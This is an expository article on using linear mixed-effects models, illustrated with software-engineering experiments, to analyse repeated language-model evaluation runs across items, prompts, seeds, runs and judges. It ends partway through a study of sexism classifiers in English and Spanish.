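# Linear mixed-effects models for repeated language-model evaluation runs: what carries over from software engineering

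## The mixed-effects model and how software engineering uses it

A linear mixed-effects model is a regression model for data in which several measurements come from the same unit, such as a person, a school or a machine. Ordinary regression treats the measurements as independent. A mixed model adds terms for the units, so it estimates both the average effect of a condition and how much the units vary around that average. Psychologists, linguists, ecologists and medical researchers use these models routinely. In empirical software engineering, where the units are mostly programmers, methodologists have recommended them for about a decade. Language-model evaluations produce similar data because benchmarks test several language models on the same questions, often repeatedly and with different wordings. Whether a mixed model suits those scores depends on what its terms estimate and whether its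 assumptions hold.

### Why repeated measurements need their own model

Suppose eight programmers each rate their own productivity nine times in an afternoon. The result is 72 numbers, but not 72 independent pieces of evidence. A programmer who rates generously does so nine times over, and one who is having a bad day drags down nine ratings. The simplest way to write this down is

y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

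Here y_ij is the j-th rating by person i, μ is the overall mean, u_i is the amount by which person i sits above or below it, and e_ij is whatever is left. Write τ² for the variance of the u's and σ² for the variance of the e's. Two ratings by one person share the same u_i, so they correlate, and the correlation equals τ²/(τ² + σ²). With n people and m ratings each, the mean of all the ratings has variance

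τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

An analyst who treats the ratings as independent computes (τ² + σ²)/(nm) instead. This divides the variance between people by 72, although the study sampled only eight people. If half of the total variance lies between people, the true variance of the mean is five times the naive figure, and the standard error is more than twice as large. Collecting ninety ratings per person would barely help, because the first term would still be τ²/8.

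When each person works under two conditions and the analyst compares the conditions, u_i appears in both scores and cancels out of the difference, so treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty. Ignoring the grouping can therefore make results look either more or less certain than they are, depending on which comparison the analyst wants.

Mixed models contain fixed effects and random effects. A fixed effect is a difference the analyst wants to estimate between named conditions, such as test-driven development and a programmer's usual habits, or model A and model B. The average slope of a measured predictor, such as nights of lost sleep, is also a fixed effect. A random effect is one sampled unit's deviation, which the model treats as a draw from a population whose variance it estimates. Researchers studying programmers, for example, are interested in participant 5 only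 as one member of the wider population of programmers. Treating participants this way requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the analysis.

A random intercept shifts all the scores of one unit up or down, like u_i above. A random slope lets the effect of a predictor differ from unit to unit. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) illustrates both with a sleep-deprivation experiment in which 18 people slept three hours a night and took reaction-time tests on ten successive days. The fixed effects were an average starting time of 251.4 milliseconds and an average slowing of 10.47 milliseconds a day. The starting times varied between people with a standard deviation of 24.74 milliseconds, and the daily slowing varied with a standard deviation of 5.92. Taken at face value, the second figure implies that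 about 95% of people have slopes between roughly −1 and 22 milliseconds a day, so a few would hardly slow down at all, which the average slope alone doesn't show.

A variance component is the part of the variance that the model assigns to one factor or interaction. The residual is the variance that remains after all the modelled factors and interactions. It includes noise and any interaction that the analyst left out. For example, some programmers may do well on parsing tasks and badly on graphics tasks. If the model has a term for programmers and a term for tasks but none for their combination, the residual includes this variation.

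Grouping factors can be crossed or nested, and a dataset can contain both patterns. Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when every programmer attempts every task. One factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within a single level of the other, as when each student belongs to one class.

### The model in one line, and how software fits it

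In matrix form the whole model is

y = Xb + Zu + e

The vector y holds the n measurements. X has a row for each measurement and a column for each fixed effect, and b holds the fixed-effect coefficients. Z also has a row for each measurement, but its columns record which unit the measurement came from, and u holds the units' deviations. The vector e holds the residuals. *Symbolic Formulae for Linear Mixed Models* (2019) gives the usual assumptions: u and e are independent of each other and normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrices G and R, respectively.

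For the eight programmers and a random intercept, Z has 72 rows and eight columns of zeros and ones. A random slope over time adds eight columns of measurement times. The model estimates the variances in G rather than fitting sixteen free coefficients to these columns. It then predicts each person's deviation by shrinking the raw estimate towards zero, and it shrinks the estimate more when that person's data are few or noisy.

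Under these assumptions, the measurements have covariance ZGZ′ + R, where Z′ is the transpose of Z. Because of how the analyst filled in Z, two ratings by one person have covariance τ² and two ratings by different people have none. R usually gives every residual the same variance and no correlation with the others. The model then treats any source of shared variation missing from Z as independent noise, and the software gives no warning.

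Most programs estimate the variances by restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the values of b and of the variances that make the observed data most probable. It tends to underestimate the variances because it measures spread around the fitted fixed effects as though those were the true ones, which is the same reason a sample variance divides by n − 1 and not n. REML uses only combinations of the data that do not depend on the fixed effects. It chooses the variances that make those combinations most probable, then computes b. *Convergence, singularity and all that* (Bates, 2025) fits the sleep data by maximum likelihood and gets standard deviations of 23.78 for the intercepts and 5.72 for the slopes, against 24.74 and 5.92 under REML. The squared standard error of the average slope under maximum likelihood is 17/18 of its REML value. With eight people instead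 of 18, the ratio would be 7/8. REML likelihoods are not comparable between models with different fixed effects, because each model uses different combinations of the data, so analysts use ordinary maximum likelihood to test one such model against another.

The sleep data also show where the uncertainty in a fixed effect comes from. Under REML, the squared standard error of the average slope is (35.1 + 7.9)/18, where 35.1 is the variance of people's true slopes and 7.9 is the variance that residual noise adds to the slope estimated from each person's ten days of data. About four fifths of the squared standard error therefore comes from having tested only 18 people, and testing each person for longer would reduce only the rest.

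### Reading an lme4 formula

Software-engineering papers usually report their models as formulas for lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The response goes to the left of a tilde and the fixed effects go to the right. Random effects go in round brackets that contain a vertical bar. What varies goes before the bar, and the units it varies over go after it. A 1 stands for the intercept.

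- `(1 | person)` gives each person a random intercept.
- `(1 | person) + (1 | task)` gives random intercepts to people and to tasks, for crossed data.
- `(1 | class/student)` is short for `(1 | class) + (1 | class:student)` and handles students nested in classes.
- `day + (day | person)` fits an average slope over days, plus a random intercept and a random slope for each person. The intercept is implicit. The model also estimates the correlation between the two.
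- `day + (1 | person) + (0 + day | person)` fits the same effects but fixes that correlation at zero. The 0 suppresses the implicit intercept. A double bar, `(day || person)`, is shorthand for the same thing.

An asterisk between predictors asks for both of them and their interaction, so `a * b` means `a + b + a:b`.

Analysts often fix the correlation at zero to make a model easier to fit. Bates and colleagues point out that moving the predictor's zero, for example by numbering the days from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9, then changes the likelihood and the predictions. Moving the zero doesn't affect the fit of a model with a free correlation. They advise fixing the correlation at zero only when the predictor has a meaningful zero. Recent versions of lme4 also accept explicit covariance structures, such as `diag()` for uncorrelated effects. This structure properly handles random effects of a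 categorical predictor, which a comparison of named conditions needs.

### Eight developers, nine ratings each

Graziotin, Wang and Abrahamsson (2014), in *Do feelings matter?*, wanted to know whether programmers' moods move together with their productivity. They watched eight developers, one at a time, while each worked for 90 minutes on a software project of their own. Four were first-year computer science students and four were professionals. Every ten minutes the developer filled in a short pictorial questionnaire on a tablet, giving ratings from one to five for valence (how attractive the task feels), arousal (how alert the person feels) and dominance (the sense of having the skills the task needs), plus a five-point rating of their own productivity. That made nine rounds each and 72 in all. The model was

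`productivity ~ (valence + arousal + dominance) * time + (1|participant) + (0 + time|participant)`

The first bracket and the asterisk expand into seven fixed effects: the three feelings, time, and the interaction of each feeling with time. The last two terms give each developer a random intercept and a random slope over the session, with no correlation between them.

Graziotin and colleagues first compared this model with a null model that had the same random effects but none of the seven fixed effects. They used a likelihood ratio test, which doubles the difference in log-likelihood and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. The result was 30.88 on 7 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value that large in fewer than one in a thousand studies, so the fixed effects jointly predict the outcome to some degree. They accounted for 38.17% of the deviance, a measure of the model's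 total misfit. Dominance contributed 22.42 percentage points and valence 13.81, while the other five terms together added less than two.

These percentages seem rather fragile. *Are Happy Developers more Productive?* (Graziotin, Wang and Abrahamsson, 2013), an earlier conference paper on the study, used the same formula on 72 measurements from eight developers and reported an explained deviance of 25.62%, split almost evenly between valence and dominance.

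The result for valence is also weaker than it looks. Its coefficient in the 2014 article is 0.04, smaller than the 0.07 for arousal, yet its F-statistic is 22.09 and arousal's is 0.49. The most likely explanation is that the F-tests are sequential. Valence comes first in the formula, so its F-statistic includes everything it shares with dominance, whereas its coefficient describes only what it adds at time zero once dominance is in the model. Developers who enjoyed the task probably also tended to feel in control of it. The data support a link between productivity and that shared component much better than they support a separate effect of valence.

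The random slopes over time came out at 0.00 for all eight developers. This is a singular fit, in which the software estimates a variance component as exactly zero, or a correlation between random effects as exactly one or minus one. A variance cannot be negative, so when the best fit would otherwise need a negative value, the estimate stops at zero. Bates describes the random effects as following a degenerate distribution, which means they can vary only within part of the space that the formula allows. Here the fitted model allows developers to differ in level but not in trend.

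A singular fit is easy to provoke on purpose. In the R Project's *test zerovar* (2026), a log of software tests, the script adds a random intercept to the sleep model for an arbitrary split of the 180 rows into 170 and 10, and lme4 prints its warning about a boundary fit. The package's help page *isSingular* describes a singular fit as a legitimate maximum-likelihood answer but lists reasons for concern: the model may be too complex for the data and so have little power, numerical failures are more likely, and the standard tests may not apply. With three or more correlated random effects, a fit can be singular even when no single variance is near zero and no correlation is near one. Statisticians disagree about the remedy, and the choice matters most when analysts decide which random slopes to keep.

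Graziotin and colleagues took the zeros to mean that the time effects did not exist. A more cautious reading is that the developers' trends differed by no more than residual noise would produce. Eight developers give very little information about a variance, so a real but moderate spread of slopes could easily produce the same zeros.

### What standardising did to the ratings

Before fitting any model, Graziotin and colleagues converted each developer's ratings to z-scores by subtracting that developer's mean and dividing by that developer's standard deviation. They did this because one person's 1 for valence may be another person's 3, but a move from 2 to 5 by the same person indicates an increase.

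However, the conversion gives every developer a mean productivity of exactly zero, which leaves almost no differences in level for the random intercept to capture. It also rules out comparisons between people, so the study can show that developers rate their productivity higher when they feel better, but not that happier developers are more productive than unhappy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in spread, so someone who wavered between 3 and 4 all afternoon counts for as much as someone who swung from 1 to 5. An evaluator who standardised scores within each language model would erase the difference between the models.

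Standardising may have helped to flatten the time slopes. If each developer's ratings must average zero, a developer whose productivity rises through the session has to start below zero, and the steeper the rise, the lower the start. Intercept and slope become strongly correlated, but the formula rules that correlation out. Assuming that time ran from 1 to 9, this restriction pulls the estimated slope variance towards zero. Bates and colleagues warn about this problem with the predictor's zero point. It probably doesn't fully explain the flat slopes, because the conference paper describes a version in which the time term kept its own intercept. That version did worse in likelihood ratio tests, and the extra intercepts ranged only from −0.02 to 0.03. The developers' trends may not have differed much to begin with.

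Converting ratings to z-scores does not, in general, make them normally distributed, although the 2014 article also states that z-scores "will follow a normal distribution". Subtracting one constant and dividing by another shifts and rescales a distribution without changing its shape. A developer who used only the ratings 3, 4 and 5 still has only three distinct values afterwards, in the same proportions as before. Pooling eight people with different means and spreads produces more distinct values and a smoother histogram, which may be why a Shapiro–Wilk test found no evidence against normality (W = 0.97). Among nine ratings, no z-score can exceed 8/3, or about 2.67, whatever the distribution, so the article does not need the rule it cites to argue that nearly all values fall within three standard deviations. The model requires normal residuals rather than normal z-scores, and the article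 did plot the residuals. Linear mixed models often tolerate five-point ratings reasonably well, but there are models designed for ordinal and right-or-wrong scores.

### Why the p-values came as bounds

lme4 does not print p-values. To turn an F-statistic into one, an analyst needs the denominator degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard error. In a simple regression this is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. In a mixed model there is usually no exact answer, because the observations are partly redundant and the degree of redundancy is itself an estimate.

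Graziotin and colleagues handled this by reporting each p-value twice, first with 64 degrees of freedom and then with 48. The 64 is the 72 observations minus seven fixed effects and the intercept. The 48 subtracts a further 16, for an intercept and a slope for each of eight people. The two versions hardly differ; for example, the p-values for arousal were 0.487 and 0.489.

Both bounds start from the number of ratings, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. In the sleep data, the degrees of freedom are far fewer than the observations. Satterthwaite's method, a common approximation, gives the average slope in the R Project's test log 17 degrees of freedom from 180 observations on 18 people, because the slope varies between people and each person amounts to roughly one observation of it. The developers' model has no random slopes for valence or dominance, so it assumes that feelings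 and productivity are linked equally strongly in everyone. If the strength of the link varied, the degrees of freedom would be nearer seven. The F-statistics for valence and dominance would still clear the 1% threshold if they stayed the same size, but allowing the link to vary would probably shrink them. The dispute over degrees of freedom is therefore largely about which units count as the sample, a question that also arises with language models.

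### Six months of test-driven development

A larger study shows the same kind of model at work on a comparison of named conditions. In test-driven development a programmer writes a test for each small piece of functionality before writing the code. Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span*, followed 30 third-year students in Bari through four programming sessions. In November 2016 the students worked in their own way. They then learned test-driven development and used it in December. The following May they worked in their own way again, and one day later with test-driven development. Two groups of 15 tackled the same four exercises in different sessions. For each outcome the researchers fitted

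`outcome ~ Period + Group + Period:Group + (1|Participant)`

Participants here are nested in groups and crossed with periods, because everyone took part in all four periods. When period had an effect, a second model included the development approach instead of period.

Period had no detectable effect on code quality (p = 0.88) or productivity (p = 0.80), but it did affect the number of tests written (p = 0.0002) and how well those tests caught artificial faults (p = 0.0017). When approach replaced period in the model, test-driven development scored higher on both test measures, with a mean of 8.96 tests against 6.43. Residuals for productivity and the number of tests failed a normality check, so Baldassarre and colleagues took the square root of productivity and the logarithm of the number of tests. This is common practice, but the coefficients then describe the transformed scores.

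The interaction of period and group was strong for quality, productivity and fault detection, and Baldassarre and colleagues attribute it to the exercises. The two groups worked on different exercises in each session, and the formula has no term for the exercise, so the effect of a hard exercise appears as one group doing badly in that session. Omitting a term for the task would be harder to justify in a benchmark, where questions usually differ a lot.

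A bigger difficulty is that all the students used the approaches in the same order. The mean number of tests rose from 4.93 to 7.83, then 7.93, then 10.10. Test-driven development could explain this pattern if its effects lingered into the third session, when the students went back to their own way of working and wrote about as many tests as in the second. Practice alone could explain it about equally well. No mixed model can separate the two explanations, because each session had only one approach.

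### Crossover experiments

A crossover experiment deals with this by varying the order. Each participant uses both techniques, A and B, but half start with A and half with B. Software-engineering researchers like the design because participants are scarce and each person serves as their own comparison.

Suppose A beats B by τ (from here on a difference between techniques, not a standard deviation), and the first period is better than the second by π for everyone. Each person's first score minus their second then averages τ + π in the AB group and −τ + π in the BA group. Half the difference between these two averages is τ, because the period effect and the stable differences between people cancel.

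Three effects complicate the comparison. A period effect, the π above, is a shift in later scores because people learn or tire. A sequence effect arises when one order of treatments is better than the other. Carryover occurs when the first technique still influences people while they use the second. If using A first changes the second score by λ_A, and using B first changes it by λ_B, the estimate becomes τ − (λ_A − λ_B)/2. The estimate is therefore biased unless the two carryover effects are equal, and adding participants does not remove the bias. Medical trials put a washout period between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. This is seldom feasible with programmers, who would have to unlearn a technique.

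Simple tests such as the t-test or the Mann–Whitney test compare scores under the two treatments and ignore the rest of the design. A mixed model can include the treatment, the period and the sequence as fixed effects and the participant as a random intercept, so it estimates the treatment effect while accounting for the others and also estimates their sizes. Sira Vegas and colleagues recommended this to software engineers in guidelines published in 2015. With the two-group design, however, the model cannot separate the sequence effect from unequal carryover. The design yields only four average scores, one for each group in each period, and after the overall mean, the treatment effect and the period effect are estimated, only one number is left to reflect both.

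Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, checked whether researchers follow the advice. They screened 136 publications that cite the guidelines and found 67 crossover experiments in 48 of them, with a median of 21 participants. For each experiment they recorded how the analysis dealt with four threats: period effects, sequence effects, carryover and differences between participants. The analyses ignored 47.0% of these threats and explicitly modelled 23.8%. Only two experiments, about 3%, modelled carryover, and none modelled all four threats. Three included a washout. Frattini and colleagues reject some researchers' argument that the design takes care of the threats by itself. Balancing the order keeps a period effect from being mistaken for a treatment effect, but the period effect is still in the scores and the analysis still has to model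 it. Every paper in the sample cites the guidelines, so practice elsewhere is probably worse.

### How much people differ from themselves

Crossover experiments are attractive if people differ a lot from one another and are fairly consistent with themselves. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, tested this by computing r, the correlation between two scores from the same participant. In the random-intercept model, r is the share of the variance that lies between people, τ²/(τ² + σ²) in the notation used for the programmers' ratings. The typical r across 35 crossover experiments was between 0.2 and 0.3, whereas the paper cites 0.7 as usual for test–retest studies in other fields.

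With n participants in each group, a difference D between the treatments and a standard deviation s, the t-statistic is D/(s√(2/n)) when each person uses one technique and D/(s√((1 − r)/n)) in a crossover, where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. An experiment with separate groups needs 64 people in each to detect a medium-sized effect with 80% power. A crossover needs 32 per sequence if r is zero, 24 if r is 0.25, and about 10 if r is 0.7. The crossover needs fewer people even at r = 0 because everyone contributes two scores, but most of the saving that researchers hope for comes from a high r, and r was low in these experiments.

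Kitchenham and colleagues worry more about what the low values imply for validity. Software engineers generally believe that skill differs widely between programmers and persists; a standard cost-estimation model, COCOMO II, gives team capability a range of 3.5 to 1. One would therefore expect the same people to score consistently across two techniques. If they do not, the participants, often students with identical training, may have been too alike, or the tasks too easy for skill to matter. The training may also have been too short for anyone to become competent, or learning one technique may have interfered with using the other, which would be another case of carryover. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right. Most of the experiments were also Kitchenham and colleagues' own earlier work, so 0.2 to 0.3 may not hold for the field at large. They advise reporting r every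 time and discussing it when it falls below 0.3. They also suggest at least 30 participants per sequence group, well above the median of 21 per experiment in the 2024 review.

Their simulations are also relevant to singular fits. They drew pairs of scores with a true correlation of 0.25. The sample correlation was negative in 24% of simulated samples with ten participants, 9% with 30, and under 3% with 60. A random intercept cannot reproduce a negative correlation, because that would require a negative variance. A mixed model fitted to such a sample would therefore estimate the variance between participants as exactly zero, even though the participants really do differ. The eight developers' flat time slopes may likewise be a result of the small sample.

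## What takes the place of participant, task and occasion in an evaluation

The participants in a software-engineering experiment are usually obvious, but several things could play that role in a language-model evaluation. A typical dataset has one row per answer, recording the model, the item (one test question or task), the prompt variant (the wording or format that posed it), the run, and perhaps the judge (a language model that scored the answer). Any of these could go after the bar in an lme4 formula as a grouping factor, and the choice determines which population the standard error refers to.

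### Three candidates for the participant

Treating language models as the participants suits questions about language models in general, such as whether they perform worse in Spanish than in English. The number of models then limits the precision, as the number of programmers did for the productivity ratings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies this approach to agents, which pair a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. The data cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks nested in nine benchmarks. The 29,923 outcomes cover at most 4% of the possible combinations, so models, scaffolds and tasks are only partly crossed.

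Most evaluations include far fewer models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats five or six models as a random sample and estimates a reliability coefficient, roughly the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Three versions of the analysis, with different data, gave 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and all three intervals ran from zero to at least 0.75. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) suggests using at least 20 models for stable variance estimates, and treating results from fewer than five as a description of the models tested. It is also doubtful that models with shared ancestors or training data can be treated as independent draws.

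In a test of whether model A beats model B, the models are named conditions and belong in the fixed effects, while the items can serve as the sample. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares conditions such as search on the same set of questions over repeated runs, and gives each question a random intercept with `(1 | prompt_ID)`. The question takes the participant's place because it goes through every condition, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The resulting standard error applies to new questions of the same kind, put to the same systems.

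Lin proposes the chat session as the unit for some psychological experiments on language models. In the worked example, a model reads a story that stresses either individualism or collectivism, then chooses among responses to a series of scenarios. The analysis uses

`score ~ condition + (1 | session_id) + (1 | item_id)`

Sessions and items are crossed because every session uses the same items. Answers within a session share a conversational history, so an odd early answer can affect all the later ones, much as a programmer's bad day affects nine ratings. The session intercept captures this shared effect.

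However, many benchmarks send every item in a fresh call, with no memory of the others. "Session 7" then just labels the seventh repeat of each item (a repeat is one more call with identical inputs), and the session intercept captures no variation unless those calls shared a server or a time of day. An evaluator can also easily open a thousand sessions with one model, which will shrink the standard error. The result would probably hold in new sessions with that model, but it might not hold for other questions or other models.

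In Lin's terms, the unit of observation is a single answer, the experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, and the unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If an evaluator averages 20 runs for each model and compares the averages, the unit of analysis is the model, even though each average comes from 20 observations.

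### Where the other factors go

| Factor | Crossed or nested | Fixed or random | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Crossed with models, nested in benchmarks | Random for claims about similar questions, fixed for claims about this benchmark | Every model answers the same items |
| Prompt variant | Crossed with items if one template serves them all, nested in items if each has its own paraphrases | Fixed for a few named formats, random for a sample of reasonable wordings | Paraphrase 3 of one question has nothing in common with paraphrase 3 of another |
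| Sampling seed | Nested in a model, item and prompt cell | Random, normally as part of the residual | The seed number has no common effect across cells |
| Training seed | Crossed with items, nested in a training method | Random for claims about the method, fixed for claims about one released model | One seed produces one trained model, which answers every item |
| Judge | Crossed with answers if every judge scores them all | Usually fixed | Evaluators pick a few judges by name |
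| Model version | Crossed with items, nested in a model family | Usually fixed | Evaluators ask about particular versions, and successive versions are not exchangeable |

lme4 treats rows with the same label as the same unit, so the labels in the data have to match the design. If an evaluator writes five paraphrases of each question and numbers them 1 to 5, `(1 | prompt)` fits only five intercepts, as if every question used the same five wordings. The correct term is `(1 | item:prompt)`, which gives each paraphrase its own intercept.

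### Sampling seeds and training seeds

The same labelling mistake is easy to make with seeds. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. A sampling seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Two models with seed 7 receive the same sequence but turn it into different text, because their probabilities differ. The same number may select "Paris" for one model and a comma for the other. This also applies when one model answers two different questions.

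A seed label such as 7 therefore has no shared effect on all the scores that carry it. A term such as `(1 | seed)` models such an effect, and its estimated variance will usually be near zero, often with a singular fit. Repeats are instead nested within a cell, which is one combination of model, item and prompt variant. With several repeats per cell, `(1 | model:item:prompt)` captures what the repeats in a cell have in common, and the residual captures how they differ. With only one answer per cell, the data cannot separate the two. A minor exception is that when one model receives two almost identical prompts with the same seed, the shared random numbers may lead to similar answers. Using a new seed for every call avoids this.

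A training seed, by contrast, sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so each seed produces a different checkpoint, or set of trained weights. Each checkpoint answers every item, so training seeds are crossed with items, and a lucky checkpoint does better across the whole benchmark. The seeds are still nested in the training method, because seed 7 for one architecture is unrelated to seed 7 for another.

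These differences can be large enough to matter. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) cites work by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych in which a lucky seed raised the scores of two leading systems for recognising names by about one percentage point. A claim about one released model concerns only the checkpoint being tested, but a claim that one training method beats another needs several checkpoints per method. Repeated answers from a single checkpoint cannot replace them. Outside evaluators of commercial models usually have only one checkpoint, so they cannot estimate the variance between checkpoints.

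### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the sampling seed has no effect. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

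The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to software that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

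Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often the top token changed across 32,640 predictions from a small Qwen model. Rerunning an input by itself never changed the top token, but running it in a batch of 32 changed 62 predictions (0.19%). In every case, the two leading tokens had been almost tied. Such rare changes add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place when the batch size changed from one to 32.

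This variation also doesn't behave like a fresh random draw for each call. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the arithmetic follows one of a few fixed paths. In one set of tests, batching affected more than half of the predictions on texts of 256 tokens but had no effect on texts of 512. Ten repeats sent back to back on a quiet server may therefore agree with one another and still differ from ten sent at a busy hour. Lin mentions that some evaluation software stores replies and returns the stored one when it receives the same prompt again. The repeats then agree perfectly and provide no new information.

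Rounding affects answers at higher temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it shifts token probabilities most when they lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and by similar amounts in different models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing a seed does not prevent these shifts, because the seed controls only the sampling.

The company that hosts the model can also affect scores. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 100 questions 90 times through Microsoft and 90 times through OpenAI, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0% respectively, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The definition of a model version should therefore include the provider.

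### Runs as occasions

Calls in the same run may share server load, hardware, time limits or an unannounced software change, so the run is the natural counterpart of an occasion. The term `(1 | run)` allows all the scores in a run to shift up or down together. Repeats within a run usually have no meaningful order, unlike a developer's nine ratings.

Variation in scores between runs does not by itself establish such a shared effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts by software agents at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The researchers ran each combination of model, temperature and scaffold ten times. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

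The 60,000 attempts came from 120 runs of 500 tasks each. If each task succeeds or fails independently, with its own probability p of success, the standard deviation of a run's score is √(m/500), where m is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. An m of about 0.11 is enough to produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and m could be as high as 0.25. Independent luck on individual tasks could therefore explain a spread of 1.5 points. A run intercept would estimate any variation between runs beyond that.

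Bjarnason and colleagues also observe that the spread never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. For one model and scaffold it rose from 0.7% to 1.2%, but with ten runs per setting, a rise of that size could easily be chance.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for shared effects over time. They asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, which they link to server load.

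The study's own figures suggest a much smaller effect. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The actual averages had a variance of about 0.0069, judging by the published strength of the cycles and their 20.3% share, so the time of the query explains almost none of it. Nearly 90 frequencies were also tested separately at the 5% level, and six were significant, when pure noise would produce about four. A random intercept for the time of the query would probably be near zero in these data. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) also reports fairly stable average scores for GPT-4.1 over five days, although responses arrived faster at the weekend.

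A single question with short answers is a weak test for agents, however, because a slow server can push many tasks in the same run past their time limits. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has recalibrated limits on time, processors and memory. The new limits and fixes to the tasks together reduced timeouts and errors.

Evaluators should therefore record the run even if its variance turns out to be negligible. They should also test all the models in every run. If model A runs on Monday and model B on Tuesday, no formula can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the day. The six-month study of test-driven development had the same problem.

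### This benchmark or questions like these

Whether items are fixed or random depends on what the evaluator wants the score to mean. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

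Let p_i be the probability that a model answers item i correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p_i over the k items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its average over the whole population of similar items. Write B for the variance of p_i between items and W for the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance between repeats of one item. With m repeats of each item, the average score has a squared standard error of

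W/(km) for benchmark accuracy

B/k + W/(km) for generalized accuracy

The second expression is the one for the programmers' mean rating, with items in place of people. The first leaves out B because repeating the evaluation uses the same items. Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 items correctly, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. After one run, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs reduce the standard error for benchmark accuracy to 0.5 points, but the one for generalized accuracy only to 2.8.

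In a mixed model, a random intercept for items, `(1 | item)`, treats the items as a sample, so it suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed effects, each with its own coefficient. A company that checks a new model against its own fixed list of test cases probably wants benchmark accuracy. A claim that a model is good at graduate-level physics is about generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication in February 2026, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

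The announcement also gives an example of two tasks with the same average score but different sources of uncertainty. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, their performance varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. Adding questions would therefore help more with the table problems, while extra repeats would help more with the arguments.

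Generalized accuracy requires a population of questions, which is often vague. Benchmark developers usually write and filter questions rather than draw them at random from a larger set. The questions may also not be exchangeable. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that chemistry questions were harder for the models than those in physics or biology. An analyst can add subject area as a fixed effect, so that questions need to be exchangeable only within each area. The question writers' difficulty labels would help less, because they were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

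### Nine language models and two languages

The study by Benito-Santos and colleagues is the closest match to the software-engineering design, because language models are the measured subjects and some of them work under both conditions. The researchers asked whether models classify sexist tweets better in English than in Spanish. For each of three architectures (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), they used an English, a Spanish and a multilingual model. All nine are encoders, fairly small models used mainly to classify text. Only the three multilingual models were tested in both languages.

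The three tasks were deciding whether a tweet is sexist, classifying its author's intention, and naming the type of sexism. The researchers scored each model on each task against both the majority label and the spread of labels from human annotators. The six single-language models had six scores each and the three multilingual models had twelve each, so each group had 36 scores. Every score came from one selected training configuration, without repeats.

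The English and Spanish tweets were different, so one set could have been harder. To adjust for this, the researchers trained a simple network on word frequencies as a baseline for each language, task and mode. The outcome was (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline), the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a model achieved. They fitted the single-language models with

`delta ~ language * task * mode + (1 | architecture / model)`

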